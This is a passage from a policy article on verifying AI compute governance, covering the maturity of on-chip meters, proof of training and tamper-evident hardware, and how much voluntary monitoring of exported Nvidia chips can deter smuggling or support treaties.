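| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Compute meters inside chips, cryptographic proof of training, hardware off-switches |
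| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Training runs that can't start until several governments sign |

The paper considers these mechanisms in four scenarios: domestic regulation, agreements between two countries, treaties among many, and industry self-regulation. Its main finding is that the mechanisms most needed to verify treaties are the least mature. Of the six mechanisms, only physical inspection is fully ready to use.

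Industry self-regulation can rely on the operator's cooperation more than treaty verification can. It can use billing records because a cloud provider that has chosen to take part has little reason to falsify them. A treaty inspector has to assume that the chips' owner may be cheating with a government's help, so the inspector needs measurements that the owner can't change.

Nvidia designed the H100's existing on-chip counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware may be able to interfere with them. One proposal would instead spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each would allow a set amount of computation, then shut off an essential circuit. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another proposal puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves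 the AI chip.

In proof of training, the developer saves snapshots of the model as it trains, and an inspector later reruns a few segments to check whether each one leads from one snapshot to the next. This could show that a declared training run happened as described, but researchers haven't yet found a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would take another 4 years to become widespread enough. If the firms started in December 2026, the mechanisms would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that by then chip manufacturing may be less concentrated in a few companies, which would make it harder to get such features into every chip.

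Ansari based his ratings on a review of published work rather than on tests, and he chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. Some ratings may already be out of date. For example, he rated software location checks as near-term a month before Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available, although that tool's accuracy is still unclear. The workload classifiers mentioned earlier count as deployable only where customers cooperate, because nobody has systematically tested them against deliberate evasion.

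### What an international agreement would demand

Coverage that is good enough to produce leads may be far too low for a treaty. If inspectors monitored 99.9% of the 31 million H100-equivalents in use, 31,000 would go unmonitored. At 40% utilisation, that many could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in about three months. The chips would have to be connected to one another, so 31,000 scattered across hundreds of small companies would be much less worrying. But a country that wanted to break the agreement would need to hide only one or two large data centres, and under a voluntary scheme it could decline to enrol them instead of hiding them.

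A scheme run by Nvidia can't impose monitoring on Huawei's customers or on a government's own machines. Joining a treaty is also voluntary, but a country that joins has to make its own companies comply, as the United States eventually did for chemical plants.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Baker and colleagues that Avellar and Grunewald cite, describes six layers of verification. Using several layers helps because a cheat has to get past all of them. If each of the six had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that all six would miss it would be under 2%. The chance would be higher if the layers could fail together, as could happen with six reports that all depend on the same company's signing key.

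Other work from 2025 agrees with Ansari about what is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Barnett and colleagues saw no technical obstacle to periodic inspections of data centres, but rated the readiness of on-chip mechanisms as low. Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, were confident that some version was feasible. But they thought that early versions might have to compromise on security, and that strong physical protection could take several years.

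Politics could be a bigger obstacle than engineering. Some designs would let an outside authority disable chips by withholding a licence. Few governments would want a rival to have that power over their data centres, and proposals to share it among several countries are still outlines. A meter that can report but not disable chips might be easier to accept.

Ansari argues that treaty hardware only needs to be tamper-evident, meaning that inspectors can tell when someone has interfered with it, as they can in nuclear inspections. This is easier to achieve than making hardware impossible to break into, but it works only if inspectors can visit and a broken seal has consequences. A voluntary scheme provides neither once an operator has withdrawn.

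### When partial monitoring still helps

Supporters of early monitoring can accept most of this and reply that a scheme doesn't have to catch everyone. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check people can evade can still be valuable if it makes evasion more expensive. They also think export checks would test methods for later international agreements. Whether a voluntary scheme delivers these benefits depends on how it chooses which chips to monitor and what happens when a check fails.

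Monitoring deters smugglers only if they cannot easily switch to unmonitored suppliers. At present they can, because at least 95% of the compute outside the United States and China is not in Nvidia's scheme. Very large buyers would find switching harder, as large cloud customers do, but only if every one of the few suppliers able to serve them had to enrol.

Monitoring a small share of chips could still deter large diversions if Nvidia, rather than the operator, chose which ones. Suppose Nvidia picked 1% of exported chips at random and required their buyers to keep them reporting. A diversion of 1,000 chips would almost certainly include at least one monitored chip, and on average about ten from the same shipment would stop reporting together. A diversion of 100 chips would have a 63% chance of including at least one. Under a voluntary scheme with the same 1% coverage, a smuggler could buy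 exclusively from operators that hadn't joined, so no monitored chips would go missing.

Enrolment shortens investigators' list of suspects, but in the earlier example 10% enrolment cuts it only from 10,000 operators to 9,010, while 95% enrolment cuts it to 595. A small scheme is more likely to produce a useful lead when an enrolled reseller's chips disappear after a later sale, because an honest reseller will want to help find them. BIS would then need the staff to follow up the lead and trace the buyer.

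Of the benefits of voluntary monitoring, testing the tools depends least on how many chips are monitored. Data from 100,000 GPUs is enough to show how often healthy chips miss a report, how many alarms bad connections cause and which software updates break the monitoring agent. But honest customers don't try to deceive the system, so a low error rate among them is no evidence that a smuggler couldn't. Nvidia could test that by giving an independent team a few hundred chips and paying it to try to fool the checks.
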